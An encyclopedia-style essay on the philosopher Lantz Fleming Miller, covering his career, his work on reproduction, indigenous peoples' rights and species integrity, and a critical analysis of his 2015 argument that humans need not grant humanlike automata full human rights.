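# Lantz Fleming Miller, philosopher of technology and human rights: career and work

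## Education, university posts and range of work

Lantz Fleming Miller is a moral and political philosopher who writes on human rights, new technologies and the moral standing of machines built to resemble people. Most readers know him from the debate over robot rights, usually through one article. *Granting Automata Human Rights* (Miller 2015) argued that people have no moral obligation to extend the full set of human rights to machines, however humanlike those machines become. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists 16 citations of that article and at most two of any of his other works there, which is a rough measure of how much better known the article is. The rest of his writing covers a much wider range of subjects. The year before the article appeared, he finished a dissertation on whether there is any good reason to have children.

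### Training and the dissertation

According to Ashoka University in India, where he later taught, Miller took an MA in philosophy and an MFA in writing at Columbia University, then a PhD in philosophy at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). The doctorate dates from February 2014, but the university gives no dates for the Columbia degrees. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Why Should One Reproduce?* (2014), Miller credits Bernard Rollin, known for his work on animal ethics, with first urging him into philosophy. Carol Gould supervised the dissertation and Noël Carroll chaired the examining committee.

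In his dissertation, Miller distinguishes between whether people may have children and whether they should. Worries about overpopulation had led philosophers to ask the first question, which concerns permission, so a "yes" leaves a person free to have children or not. Miller asked whether people should have children, and why, because a "yes" would give them a positive reason to do so. He adds that a "no" to either question forbids having children. For the second question, this is true only if "no" means that people ought not to have children, rather than merely that they have no duty to.

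Before he could answer, Miller had to show that having a child is open to moral judgment. He argues that reliable birth control made it a decision, though people had long treated it as something that happened to them, and he draws on John Dewey for the view that every deliberate act is open to moral assessment. He then addresses three bodies of thought that seem to block his question. The first is population ethics, with the non-identity problem that Derek Parfit made famous. A policy that changes who conceives and when also changes which people are born, so those who later live with its bad effects cannot complain that they would have been better off without it. The second is older moral theory, including Kant's and Mill's, which contains little about reproduction as such. The third is David Benatar's then-recent argument that it is better never to come into existence, which rests largely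 on comparing the pains of life with its pleasures.

The main idea of the thesis is Miller's answer to Benatar. He argues that pleasure and pain cannot be the final measure of value, because people value pleasure for what it contributes to something they value more, life in and of itself. He calls this valuing of life "volio" and treats it as the source of all other human values. Cultures differ in how they rank it. Miller uses evidence from anthropology and archaeology to examine what human beings are like and which social conditions suit them. He concludes that where a culture ranks volio high, its members should have children. To his dismay, he did not find those conditions in industrial societies. He does not tell people in such societies to have no children, and he conjectures that choosing not to have them would not be wrong even where conditions are good.

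Miller tries to connect what anthropologists observe with what people ought to do through an account of rationality. He holds that being rational means following a set of precepts that Western cultures worked out over millennia, one of which is to base belief and action on empirical knowledge. Someone who accepts both the precepts and the anthropology then has a reason to act on the anthropology. The argument depends on both conditions, so it will not persuade a reader who doubts that field studies can establish which ranking of values suits human beings. Miller himself claims only that his answer is plausible.

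### Posts

Miller's affiliations are known mostly from the address lines on his papers, which show where he was when a paper appeared but not when a job began or ended. In 2015 he gave his address as the CUNY Graduate Center in New York. Miller (2017) wrote *Responsible research for the construction of maximally humanlike automata*, an article on research consent, from the philosophy department of the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. According to Twente's record, the journal published the article online in July 2017 but did not print it until December 2020, so citations that date it to 2020 are misleading about when he was there. By 2020 he had moved on. In a paper on care robots, Miller (2020) gave his address as Ashoka University in India, along with a CUNY e-mail account.

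Ashoka University's profile lists Miller as a visiting associate professor of philosophy. In a testimonial on the university's *Past Permanent Faculty Members* page, which also includes former visitors, he recalls teaching Political Theory and Critical Thinking there. He mentions a "global shakeup" early in the semester, presumably the pandemic in the spring of 2020, and writes about the job in the past tense. Yet his 2024 book still lists him in Ashoka's philosophy department, and the author note to the May 2025 paperback of his *The Rationality Project* describes him as a visiting professor there who has also taught at Twente and at institutes in Paris and New York. Author notes are often out of date, so his present post is uncertain, and no public source establishes a later one.

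### Range of work

The profile lists moral and socio-political philosophy as his speciality, with interests that include the nature of value, the effects of technology on individuals and cultures, the origins of patriarchy, ethnicity and equality. According to the profile, he leans towards naturalism, roughly the view that whatever exists belongs to the natural world and that philosophy should work alongside the sciences, but he doubts that the sciences hold the key to all truth and knowledge. He thinks some philosophical problems may last as long as there are reflective beings. The dissertation fits this description because it takes its picture of human beings from anthropology, but takes the reason to act on that picture from elsewhere.

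Miller's interest in technology began with driving. In a 2011 paper on the ethics of driving, he objected that ethicists tend to start from a theory of what technology does to human life, which then biases their verdict. He proposed starting from the driver, who is responsible for using a car as for any other action. He weighed considerations such as autonomy, environmental damage, land use and health, and left the final judgement open.

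Other papers have nothing to do with machines. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*, Miller asked whether the study of ecosystems can inform ethics, reversing the usual direction of environmental ethics, which instructs people how to treat ecosystems. In 2022 he argued that Plato's *Symposium*, in which earlier readers had found comic elements, is itself a comedy. He also kept working on the question of having children, and in *Kantian approaches to human reproduction* (2021) he searched Kant's writings for arguments on both sides. Over the same years he published on indigenous peoples and on proposals to redesign the human species, work that leads more directly to the 2015 article.

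He has also put his philosophical concerns into fiction. Grand Viaduct, a press in Colorado Springs, published both of his novels. *City Limit* (2013) is about children in a rich democracy who grow up among weapons and narcotics, so hidden that census takers miss them. *Beholt, the Man* (2015) follows two friends, Stuart Beholt and Alby Tolby, from the adventurous software of their university days to ever larger technological projects. The title plays on Nietzsche's *Ecce Homo*, and the novel is about Nietzschean ambition.

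The longest of his later works grew out of his dissertation. Jonathan Adler, a philosopher who guided the early stages of the thesis and died before Miller finished it, had urged him to expand a passing remark on the nature of rationality. The expansion became a separate project and, ten years later, a book, *The Rationality Project*, published by Palgrave Macmillan (Miller, 2024). Miller starts from the complaint that economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers all use the word "rationality" without making sure they mean the same thing. He collects 21 senses of the word, a number he admits is partly arbitrary, and asks whether one of them can explain the others.

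Robert Nozick had explained rationality as a trait that evolved because it made organisms fitter. Miller grants that rationality may have arisen this way but objects that Nozick's account does not unite the word's many senses. His leading candidate, from his dissertation, is rationality as a long cultural project with its own precepts, which he suggests summarising as "Optimal belief, maximal openness". He offers the resulting order of explanation as one possibility among several. The last chapter applies the theory to the decision to have children. Miller left the full explanation of all 21 candidates to a manuscript on PhilArchive, so the book omits part of the comparison behind his choice.

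### The terms he uses

A being has moral status when others must take its interests into account for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a stone wrongs at most its owner. Miller divides those who write about the moral status of machines into realists, who base it on properties of the machine itself, such as sentience or consciousness, and social-relational theorists, who base it on the relationships people form with the machine. Today's industrial robots and robot vacuum cleaners fall far short of the usual realist tests. Miller observes that nobody designed them to feel anything, to have goals in life or to want to go on existing. His own arguments mostly concern the maximally humanlike automaton, a hypothetical machine that no observer could tell from a human being by its looks, speech or behaviour.

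A being can have moral status without having rights, and can have some rights without having all of them. A dog, for example, has a claim against cruelty but no claim to a vote. Miller therefore distinguishes "human rights", a loose term that need not cover every right in law, from "full human rights", the complete set in the major international documents. He names two of these documents. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, protects liberty and security in Article 3, forbids slavery in Article 4 and degrading treatment in Article 5, and also covers privacy and fair pay. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, from 2007, adds rights that peoples hold as groups, such as self-determination.

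The second document makes the definition demanding and slightly odd. People who belong to no indigenous group do not hold the rights specific to such groups, so most human beings lack the "complete set" if the phrase is taken literally. Miller presumably means that any human being is eligible for whatever rights apply to his or her situation. The definition still serves his purposes, because he can refuse machines the whole set and leave open whether they should have a few of those rights.

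Two of Miller's other definitions also affect the argument. "Moral rights" are rights that some moral system supports, whether or not any government or charter has endorsed them. A "person" is a human being, a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Many philosophers use "person" more broadly, and Justin Leiber, whom Miller discusses, had argued in the 1980s that apes and machines might be persons. Miller sets that question aside to keep his argument simple. His definition does not settle what machines deserve, but under it a reader cannot argue that a machine has human rights because it is a person.

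Miller prefers the word "automaton" to "robot" and hopes that philosophers and engineers will follow him. He argues that "robot" suggests something mechanical, awkward and slavish, which influences people's thinking before any argument begins. "Automaton" is broader, since it includes older figures such as the golem of Jewish legend, and more exact, since at root it means a thing that acts by itself. He traces the problem to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but he misprints its title and wrongly describes its robots, which are manufactured workers, as sex slaves. The history otherwise supports him. The Sentience Institute notes in its account of the robot-rights debate that "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, "forced labour", and that the play already contains a league that campaigns for better treatment of the robots.

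Miller anticipates the objection that a word's origin proves nothing about its current meaning. He answers that he is objecting to a connotation the word still carries. He also argues that wanting to own a slave of any kind, even a horse or a car, is bad for the owner's character. On this point he disagrees with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who titled a 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. Miller shares much of her view that machines are there for people to use, but suggests that she should have called them tools. His own word, "automaton", is less neutral than he hopes, since in everyday English it also means someone who acts without thinking.

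## From the rights of peoples and species to the rights of machines, 2013 to 2015

Two years before his article on automata, Miller published *Rights of self-delimiting peoples* (2013) in the same journal, *Human Rights Review*. He uses "self-delimiting" for indigenous peoples who generally avoid all contact with the larger society around them. Lawyers more often call them peoples in voluntary isolation. *When Contact Kills*, a law-review article from the time of the COVID pandemic, puts their number at over 10,000, most of them in the Amazon and the Gran Chaco of Paraguay. Many had some contact with outsiders and then retreated from it. According to the Wikipedia article *Uncontacted peoples*, the campaign group Survival International found robust evidence in 2025 of 196 uncontacted peoples in ten countries.

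Miller complains that the recent growth of indigenous rights has not helped peoples who avoid contact. New charters and government policies have helped peoples such as the Inuit, who deal with states and can press claims against them. But the word "indigenous" is deliberately ambiguous, so it is unclear whom a charter covers. A people that avoids contact is also unknown to the institutions that might protect it, and has no voice in them. Those institutions generally ask for proof that a group is a genuine indigenous people, such as a history of contact and evident occupation of land. Asking for a history of contact is nearly self-defeating, because a people would have to give up its isolation to qualify for help in keeping it.

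Miller calls for clear, special protection of these peoples' rights to their culture, and he wants both theorists and institutions to rethink how rights apply to them. Theory matters here because a right usually has a holder who can claim it, but these peoples will never appear before a court, and outsiders must infer what they want from their staying away. That inference is fairly safe for a group that met outsiders and withdrew, but less safe for one that has never had the choice. Regional bodies have still adopted a similar default. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* discusses self-determination together with a "principle of no contact", and the 2016 American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples directly addresses peoples in voluntary isolation.

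### A right to be one's own kind

*Is Species Integrity a Human Right?* (2014) extends the wish to be left alone from peoples to the whole species. Miller starts from proposals to change the basic constitution of *Homo sapiens* by significantly altering the genome, implanting microchips in the brain and using related techniques, in some cases to guide humanity into new species. George Annas and Francis Fukuyama had already argued that cloning and other forms of genetic engineering were threatening enough to call for the absolute prohibitions of human rights (Cochrane 2012). Miller objects that nobody had made clear what a right to species integrity would rest on. A technology can be dangerous without violating anyone's rights, and no rights document explicitly gives individuals a right to species integrity.

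He looks for the missing basis among cultures that reject technological society and prefer to keep their own practices. If rights documents protect that refusal, they already protect some people from being remade by other people's techniques. Miller argues that a careful reading of these documents finds an implicit right to species integrity. Article 8 of the United Nations declaration on indigenous peoples, for instance, protects them against forced assimilation and the destruction of their culture. In *Anticipating the ultimate innovation, volitional evolution*, Miller (2015) cites his 2013 and 2014 papers for the claim that this declaration guarantees groups the right to stay out of industrial culture. He had sounded less confident in 2013, when he described the same peoples' rights as largely unprotected, though a right can exist on paper without being protected in practice.

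Miller also argues, without relying on the case of indigenous peoples, that the right is necessary to retain the foundations of rights documents and institutions. The evolution paper suggests why. Theories and declarations of human rights build on what kind of being a human is, so if technicians change the kind, the rights may no longer fit those who hold them. Miller states the resulting claim most plainly in his article on automata, where he writes that a person has a right to be the kind of being he or she is. He adds that humans have a right to be their species, and that animals would by extension have a comparable right.

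Both arguments leave a gap. A people may have a right to its practices, but people remain human when their practices change, so protecting a culture does not by itself protect biology. The argument from foundations would also apply to ageing and death, which rights documents take for granted, yet it would be odd to conclude that a medicine against ageing violates human rights.

*Heritable human genome editing*, an article written after the reported birth of the first genome-edited babies in 2018, offers a rival account of the law. It reviews the existing prohibitions in international human rights law on interfering with the genome of future people, and concludes that they are best understood as "self-defence" provisions and not as individual or collective rights. On this view, the bans can be justified without the right Miller was looking for.

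People who want to change are a harder case for Miller. A right to be what one is normally leaves its holder free to become something else. Freedom of religion also protects people who convert, and a people's right to stay apart does not oblige any of its members to stay. Read this way, the right to species integrity protects people from alterations they have not agreed to, but still allows anyone who wants a brain chip to have one. Miller goes somewhat further, suggesting that acknowledging the right could, for practical reasons, limit the freedom of those who propose to manipulate the species.

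How far such a limit could go depends on the practical reasons for it, and Miller's evolution paper suggests some. Children whose parents redesign them have not consented, and people who remain unaltered would have to share a society with new species they never asked for. The argument about children is stronger because someone else makes the choice for them. But ordinary reproduction also determines a child's genes without the child's consent, so Miller needs to claim that deliberate design differs morally from chance. The argument about society is weaker because many inventions change the lives of people who did not want them, and this rarely counts as a violation of their rights. The right therefore looks well founded as a protection against compulsion, but doubtful as a reason to stop adults who alter only themselves.

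In *The composite redesign of humanity's nature*, Miller (2018) later raised a worry that does apply to such an adult. People identify with what they and their friends and family are, and if they alter that identity beyond a certain point, they lose themselves in "a kind of living death". That may be a good reason not to make such a change, but it is a weaker reason for anyone else to forbid it.

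Concern for liberty can also support Miller's position. The philosopher Julian Savulescu had argued that prospective parents have a moral duty to use genetic testing of embryos to select for better traits. Miller fears that such a duty could become legally enforceable, and he points out that no human-rights document mentions a right to the best possible genes. To secure that right, a state might have to restrict reproduction and freely chosen sex, and it would override groups that have stayed out of industrial culture. Miller observes that many promoters of human enhancement are libertarians, yet their programme could end in something totalitarian. Savulescu argues for a moral duty, though, which need not become a legal one, so Miller's objection is strongest against people who would write that duty into law.

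### Who would control evolution, and could they do it responsibly?

Philosophers and scientists had increasingly described humanity as able to "control our own evolution". In *We Now Control Our Evolution*, Miller (2014) asks who "we" are. The word could mean all living humans together, a leader who guides the species, each individual acting separately, or some mixture of these in which a market shapes the outcome. Miller finds difficulties in all four readings. He accepts that how the species handles its future through technology matters enormously, but proposes that people understand their role as something other than controlling evolution.

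The 2015 paper argues that if "we" means all seven billion or more people, everyone would have to agree to the programme and act together. Most people would also have to invest in it so that distant descendants could belong to another species. If leaders acted for everyone, they would have to persuade or coerce the population, so a programme meant to produce more peaceful humans might begin with violence.

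Miller also considers a few hundred colleagues who alter their genes and isolate their offspring for several generations. He finds this conceivable, but argues that the founders would not evolve, because they would be making a new species out of other people. To continue the project, they would have to design descendants who willingly carry it on and cannot undo the design, and those descendants would have less will of their own than the founders had. This is an effective objection to an open-ended programme of self-directed evolution, but, as Miller more or less concedes, it does not apply to a group content to change its descendants once.

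He sees fewer logical problems when individuals choose for themselves, such as one person in Italy and later another in Belarus. But he requires that enough of the original person remain for the altered one to be able, in theory, to change back. Otherwise, the original person has ceased to exist rather than become something else. It is hard to tell how much this condition rules out, since almost any change might be reversible in theory, while ordinary changes such as growing up are irreversible in fact. One person's transformation is also not evolution in the biological sense. Nor would evolution be controlled if it were left to the market, because buyers who adopt different techniques might drift into a new species without anyone directing the change.

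Most of the paper is about whether "evolution" is the right word. Biologists sometimes use it narrowly, for any change in how common different versions of a gene are within a population. Directing evolution in that sense is not new, since two musicians who marry and have children may be doing it if musical ability is partly genetic. The word also covers the long process by which new species arise through variation, selection and some kind of reproductive isolation. Defenders of the project can reply that space colonies would supply the isolation and biotechnology the variation, and that people could build an environment that favours health, intelligence and beauty. Miller answers that evolution shaped the needs and cultures from which people get their standards for such traits, so the project would remain part of the process it was meant to control.

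That answer is too broad, because evolution also shaped the tastes of plant breeders, who still direct what happens to their crops. Miller himself notes that Darwin borrowed the term "natural selection" from the artificial selection of horticulture. His argument about values is stronger. Somebody has to decide which traits are good, some people will disagree, and biology cannot settle the disagreement.

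Miller doubts that people could responsibly create new species from their own, even if he is wrong about the biology and they are able to do it. Nature is not a moral agent, so nobody can hold it liable for *Homo sapiens* or the fruit fly, but people would be culpable for any species they made. They could not reliably foresee what the new creatures would need or which rights they might have. Because human societies are organised around human needs, the new creatures might require a society of their own, ready before they grew up. If buyers wanted different designs, this problem would arise for each one.

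If the idea is instead incoherent, as Miller believes, then selling products under its name is misrepresentation, and it is fraud if the seller knows the idea is incoherent. He compares it to marketing a time machine after time travel has proved scientifically inconceivable. He asks promoters to drop the word "evolution", which would resolve this complaint. His worries about responsibility for the new creatures would remain, and they apply to any humanlike being that people might make.

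### The documented link to automata

The article on automata cites only one of these earlier works, the species-integrity paper, in a note. Miller attaches the note to a passage where he says that humans' existence as the kind of creatures they are is a given, which no one decided. There he restates the right to be one's own kind and extends it to animals. He does not say whether a machine, once built, would have a right to remain the kind of thing it is. His case against granting machines full human rights rests on other grounds, so the note shows his continuing interest in the subject more than it shows that his argument depends on the earlier paper.

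The declaration on indigenous peoples supports the argument about species integrity and is also one of the two documents Miller uses to define full human rights. In both 2015 papers, he contrasts the natural origin of humans, for which nobody is responsible, with deliberate making, which someone is responsible for.

Miller was probably working on machines and on human redesign at roughly the same time, so it is unlikely that each paper simply led to the next. He consulted most of the web sources for the automata article in April and May 2014. The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* received his evolution paper that July, and the species-integrity paper came out the same year.

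In the automata article, Miller explains that he took up the subject because engineers are increasingly likely to build humanlike automata. He thinks this prospect calls for thorough analysis, much as human cloning did. It is reasonable to infer that his earlier work on what human beings are and who may remake them also led him to the question, though he does not say so in the article. He later brought the subjects together in a 2021 review essay, listed on PhilArchive, on three authors, including David Gunkel, who wrote *Robot Rights*. In it Miller warns that tampering with what the human being is may infringe a right "to be whatever one is", and he again appeals to the declaration on indigenous peoples.

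## The 2015 argument that humans need not grant automata full human rights

Miller begins *Granting Automata Human Rights* with two arguments that he means to refute. One is about moral progress and uses Peter Singer's image of an expanding circle. Ancient Greece reserved full citizenship for freeborn Greek men, and the early United States reserved full rights for freeborn white men. Black people, Asians, women, people born into slavery and eventually homosexuals gained those rights too, and some animals gained at least a few. Engineers now plan to make automata increasingly humanlike, so by this argument sufficiently capable automata should one day enter the circle.

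The other argument concerns security. Automata might surpass humans, and frightened people might then want to curtail the automata's rights. Doing so would contradict the reasons for having human rights, and Isaac Asimov warned in his fiction that machines deprived of rights could become a threat. Miller thinks the security argument builds on the expanding circle, presumably because people can curtail only rights that automata already have a claim to. He also replies directly that fear is a poor reason to grant rights to beings with no other claim to them.

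Miller argues that humans need not grant an automaton full human rights even if it has human sentience, intelligence and consciousness, and even if it is capable of love. In his view, such a machine would still lack the kind of origin that humans and animals have.

### The predicates

Miller states the difference with predicates, which in logic are statements with blanks for the things they describe.

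| Predicate | In words |
|---|---|
| A(x) | x came into existence |
| C(x,y) | y constructed x |
| P(x,y,z) | y constructed x for purpose z |
| AS(x) | x simply came to be, with no constructor and no purpose |
| AS′(x) | x somehow came to be, and public institutions take no view on who or what caused it, or why |

Whatever someone constructed has come into existence, so C and P each imply A. The reverse does not hold, because a thing can come to exist without a constructor. Miller also assumes that C and P go together, since people who construct things have some purpose in doing so. He sets aside flukes, such as a lightning strike that makes a hammer knock a rock into the shape of a plate. AS rules out both a constructor and a purpose:

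AS(x) → ¬[C(x,y) ∧ P(x,y,z)]

Automata satisfy C and P. Miller believes that humans satisfy AS, but many religious people believe that God made humans for a purpose. Miller calls such a belief a comprehensive doctrine, a term he takes from John Rawls and narrows to views of how and for what purpose humans came to exist. A liberal democracy may not impose a comprehensive doctrine on citizens who reject it. But AS denies that humans have a maker, so it too looks like a comprehensive doctrine. Miller therefore adds AS′, which a believer can accept as a rule for making laws while still holding in private that God made humanity. He argues that this believer and the atheist who accepts AS should reach the same conclusion about automata.

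The archived copy of the article is an uncorrected proof. It prints the three-place predicate as C(x,y,z) in one place and misspells David Gunkel's name as "Gankel".

### Why a missing maker would matter

Miller uses the term "existential normative neutrality" for the way humans came to exist. Nobody decided that there should be human beings or followed a rule in producing them. Morality concerns what people do, so it doesn't apply to the arrival of the species. It does apply to building an automaton, because people can choose whether to build one, as they can choose whether to steal. A community could adopt a rule against building certain sorts of automata.

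Miller connects this difference to rights by claiming that theories and declarations of human rights share the theme of protecting people from having others' purposes imposed on them without consent. He looks for this theme in the Western tradition. Grotius derived natural law from humanity's social and rational nature. Hobbes, Locke and Kant treated certain rights as part of being human, and Thomas Pogge has described a later shift to secular, political justifications. According to Miller, none of these theories requires humans to exist for a purpose. Because the species came into being without one, anyone who wants a purpose has to find one, and rights protect that search. An automaton, like a shovel, already has a purpose. Without the purpose of digging, Miller says, a shovel is a mass of metal. Miller concludes that automata lack something basic to why humans have rights, so humans have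 no moral obligation to grant them the full set.

The argument has one clear advantage over theories that base rights on mental capacities, which struggle to explain why humans with little intelligence or sentience have full human rights. Miller can say that these humans have the same origin as everyone else.

The argument's weakest point is the move from "rights do not depend on a purpose" to "rights depend on having no purpose". The history supports only the first claim. Miller writes that natural law theory "allows" humans to be existentially neutral, and a theory that allows this may also allow rights for beings with a maker. Locke is a counterexample to the second claim, since he argued that people may not harm one another because they are God's workmanship. A neutral origin is also not enough for full rights, since animals have one too and Miller does not think they should vote.

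Miller considers the related objection that if public institutions can ignore what believers say about humanity's purpose, they could also ignore an automaton's purpose. He replies that this is a category error, because the automaton's purpose is a demonstrable fact, while the believer's claim is a doctrine that nobody can verify. The evidence does differ, but it is hard to see why that should count against the automaton. If rights exist to protect beings from imposed purposes, a being with a documented imposed purpose seems to need them more. The reply would also make human rights depend on future discoveries. If scientists proved that extraterrestrials had bred humans as miners, few people would conclude that human rights had lapsed. Miller excludes such cases because they are science fiction, though he defends his own maximally humanlike automaton as a useful extreme case even if nobody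 can ever build one.

### The limits of the conclusion and the voting example

Miller argues that humans are not obliged to grant automata full human rights. He does not argue that doing so would be wrong, so a society could still choose to grant them. His argument also covers only the full set of rights. According to the summary of his article in *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*, from the Sentience Institute, he thinks there may be some justification for giving automata rights to property, religion, free speech and assembly, but not to reproduction or voting.

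Miller sees that allowing automata some human rights exposes his argument to a slippery slope. If automata hold some rights and become more humanlike, people may gradually grant them others, until a line between most rights and all rights looks arbitrary. His answer for now is that the difference in kind between humans and automata entitles humans to draw a line and to decide what sort of society they live in. But automata differ from humans in having a constructor, and this is equally true whether the right in question is speech or voting, so deciding where the line should fall requires a separate reason for each right.

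Miller imagines a democracy of one million people in which automata have full human rights. A Silicon Valley "Zillionaire" finds a cheap way to manufacture thousands of maximally humanlike automata there, and builds them all to vote for him or for his favourite tyrant. With enough of them, he can overturn the democracy.

Relatively few machines might be enough. Miller gives no vote totals, but suppose that 600,000 people vote and the tyrant loses by 290,000 to 310,000. Adding 20,001 obedient automata, about 2 per cent of the population, would reverse the result. If the opponent were more popular, the manufacturer would have to build more automata, but it can do that faster than a party can win over voters.

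Miller expects the reply that the democracy could protect itself in some other way and let the automata keep their vote. He answers that any such protection would curtail rights, but this is too quick. A law could forbid manufacturers to build voters whose choice is fixed in advance, which would restrict manufacturers without affecting the rights of existing automata. The danger in the example also comes from one man's control over many votes, so it would disappear if the automata made up their own minds, even though someone had still built them. The example therefore gives good reason to deny the vote to machines that someone controls, but little reason to deny it to machines merely because someone built them.

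### Past exclusions, farm children and machines with their own aims

The expanding circle raises an objection to Miller's distinction. Societies once excluded women and nonwhites as different in kind, some even claiming that they had no souls, and his distinction looks like another such excuse. Miller disputes the history. Missionaries worked hard to convert nonwhites, and women took part in religious rites to secure their place in heaven, so most people evidently thought that both had souls. He argues that the excluders pointed to conduct, roles and responsibility instead. Even if he is right, this shows only that people gave a different bad reason, not that origin is a good one. He argues more convincingly that his own test could never exclude a group of humans, since all humans share the same origin.

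Children are a harder case because a couple may have a child to help on the farm. Miller answers that the parents' purpose does not define the child, who can refuse it, and that the species as a whole did not come into existence through any such plan. An automaton cannot refuse its purpose in this sense. If its builders made it to prove how clever they are, that remains its defining purpose even if it escapes and spends its life "sipping cocktails by the seashore".

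However, the escaped automaton has done everything that the child does by leaving the farm, since it has dropped its makers' plan and lives as it likes. The Zillionaire could not rely on its vote, either. The only remaining answer is the one about the species, which applies a fact about how a kind began to each of its members. Rights mostly belong to individuals, and many individual humans exist because someone decided that they should. Miller maintains that a couple or an in-vitro fertilisation clinic creates a human being only in a loose sense, by letting an existing biological process run.

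To test this answer, suppose that a laboratory assembles a human genome from chemicals and grows a child from it to win a prize. Miller says that all beings that have arisen as *Homo sapiens* deserve full human rights, so he would presumably include her. But then being constructed for a purpose does not cancel anyone's rights, and the automaton is really disqualified because it is not human. Miller set out to explain why that should matter. If he instead excluded the child, his theory would deny full rights to a human being because of the laboratory's purpose in making her.

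Miller argues that humans need not grant full human rights to automata that reproduce, either. After several generations they may resemble humans in having no immediate constructor, but the original constructor's purposes still define them. He applies the same reasoning to an automaton that can reprogram itself and choose its own aims, since someone built it with that potential and for that purpose. On this view, no later change in the machine could affect its claim to full rights. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's account of what rights are for. If they protect beings who must find their own purposes, an automaton that does so would need the same protection, whatever its builder intended.

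Miller also considers the view, which he associates with Bruno Latour, that human hands are just another natural force, so automata arise as naturally as humans did. He replies that scissors would then qualify for human rights too, unless someone drew a new line. Drawing it at sentience would exclude scissors and include the automaton he is discussing.

### Does origin settle moral status?

Several philosophers had already said that it does not, and Miller argues against two of them. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, ties moral status closely to the capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering. He imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress whenever its owner punishes it for poor mowing or weeding. He thinks that whether the robot really suffers is a matter of fact, that a whole society could get it wrong, and that the answer bears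 on whether the owner is wronging the robot.

Miller quotes a passage in which Torrance calls it "surely irrelevant" that artificial creatures, unlike humans, came out of a laboratory, and complains that Torrance does not explain why. But Torrance's general theory does supply an explanation. If ethics is centrally about how actions affect the experience of others, a pain matters because of how it feels, regardless of the origin of the creature feeling it. The two men also disagree less than Miller suggests, because Torrance is writing about moral status. Miller could agree that nobody should torment the gardener and still deny it the right to vote.

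Bernard Baertschi, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, argued that a being's moral status depends on its essential intrinsic properties. He was writing about living organisms, not robots, in *La vie artificielle* (2009), a study published by the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology. He held that the way a being is produced is extrinsic, so an artificial organism has the same status as a natural one of the same kind. His example is a child conceived by in-vitro fertilisation. Some people condemn the parents and doctors for "playing God", but their intentions, good or bad, do not affect the child's rights.

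Miller replies to a later article, from 2012, in which Baertschi makes the same point in terms of predicates. Baertschi says that being created is a relation between a creature and its creator, and is therefore extrinsic. Miller answers that natural organisms need only the one-place predicate AS(x), while automata need C or P, so the two differ intrinsically. But the number of places in a predicate cannot show that a difference is intrinsic. To say that x simply came to be is to say that x exists and that no y constructed it, which refers to possible constructors just as much as C does. C can also be turned into a one-place predicate, "someone constructed x". Miller also uses "intrinsic" in a different sense, for whatever a thing needs in order to be the kind of thing it is. In that sense a shovel's purpose may well be intrinsic, but it does not follow that such a purpose matters morally.

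Other writers share Baertschi's conclusion. After a laboratory announced the first bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome in 2010, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) concluded in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* that an organism's genealogy does not affect its moral status. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the point to sophisticated artificial life, which they think could come to deserve consideration similar to what humans receive.

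### From not building a machine to denying it rights

Miller compares the maximally humanlike automaton to a weapon of mass destruction. In both cases, inventors want to build something and the population votes to stop them. The inventors may protest that this frustrates their pursuit of happiness, but a fair court could rule that everyone else's life and safety matter more. Miller adds that the automata themselves "will not suffer if they are not constructed".

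This much is persuasive, and Joanna Bryson reaches a similar view by a different argument. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people decide both what kind of machines to build and what status to give them. She concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. She says this does not harm the machines, unless one believes in rights of the "unbuilt". Her paper cites a 2015 work by Miller that is probably this article.

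Miller also considers what people owe an automaton that already exists, such as one the inventors built in secret. He compares it to a historic house, which has a claim to survive largely because people value it. If the house turned out to be made of explosives, they might value it negatively. He adds that the population could have voted against building the automaton without violating its interests. But once a sentient automaton exists, it has interests and, unlike a house, can suffer. Similarly, parents may not neglect a child just because they could blamelessly have chosen not to have one.

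This step is important because Miller wants humans to keep the power to correct mistakes by dismantling automata "once existing". Dismantling an automaton with a human level of consciousness would be close to killing it. The rights he is willing to consider for automata include property and free speech, but he does not mention a right to life.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that artificial beings are constructed. They argue that if such beings owe their existence to humans, humans would probably have obligations to them beyond those they ordinarily owe to strangers. Their manuscript is dated September 15, 2015, eight days before the proof of Miller's article, so it is not a reply to him. But their argument fits a view he shares with Baertschi, that people are responsible for what they bring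 into existence in a way that they are not for what nature gives them. Responsibility for a being normally adds to what one owes it.

### Gordon's case for robot rights

Gordon and Pasvenskiene's *Human rights for robots?* (2021) reviews three academic works and six popular articles. They conclude in the abstract that several opponents of robot rights rely on misleading assumptions and flawed arguments, but they don't name these opponents there, so the criticism is not specifically of Miller. In a note, they quote Miller's remark that anyone who argues from animal rights to robot rights must still account for the "ontological leap" from animals and humans to automata.

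Another of their notes points to a disagreement with Miller about what rights are. Gordon and Pasvenskiene hold that humans discovered human rights by reasoning and did not invent them. Miller writes that humans "discern, affirm, and thereby realize" these rights, and infers that humans are in a fair position to decide which kinds of entity hold them. If rights are discovered, a society that denies them to automata could be mistaken, as earlier societies were when they denied them to women.

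In a 2024 review of one of Gunkel's books, Miller himself found the critics' arguments against robot rights much weaker than the advocates' arguments for them (*David J. Gunkel. Person, Thing, Robot*). John-Stewart Gordon has since argued for robot rights at book length in *The Robot Rights Manifesto*. Its central thesis, according to Seval's 2026 review (*John-Stewart Gordon (2026) The Robot Rights Manifesto*), is that artificial beings deserve moral status, and ultimately rights, once they cross morally relevant thresholds. Gordon follows the widening of the moral circle from the abolition of slavery to animal rights and presents artificial beings as the possible next step. He then adapts Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's political theory of animal rights into tiered citizenship for humanoid machines, and ends with a "Robot Bill of Rights" that gives them responsibilities as well as protections.

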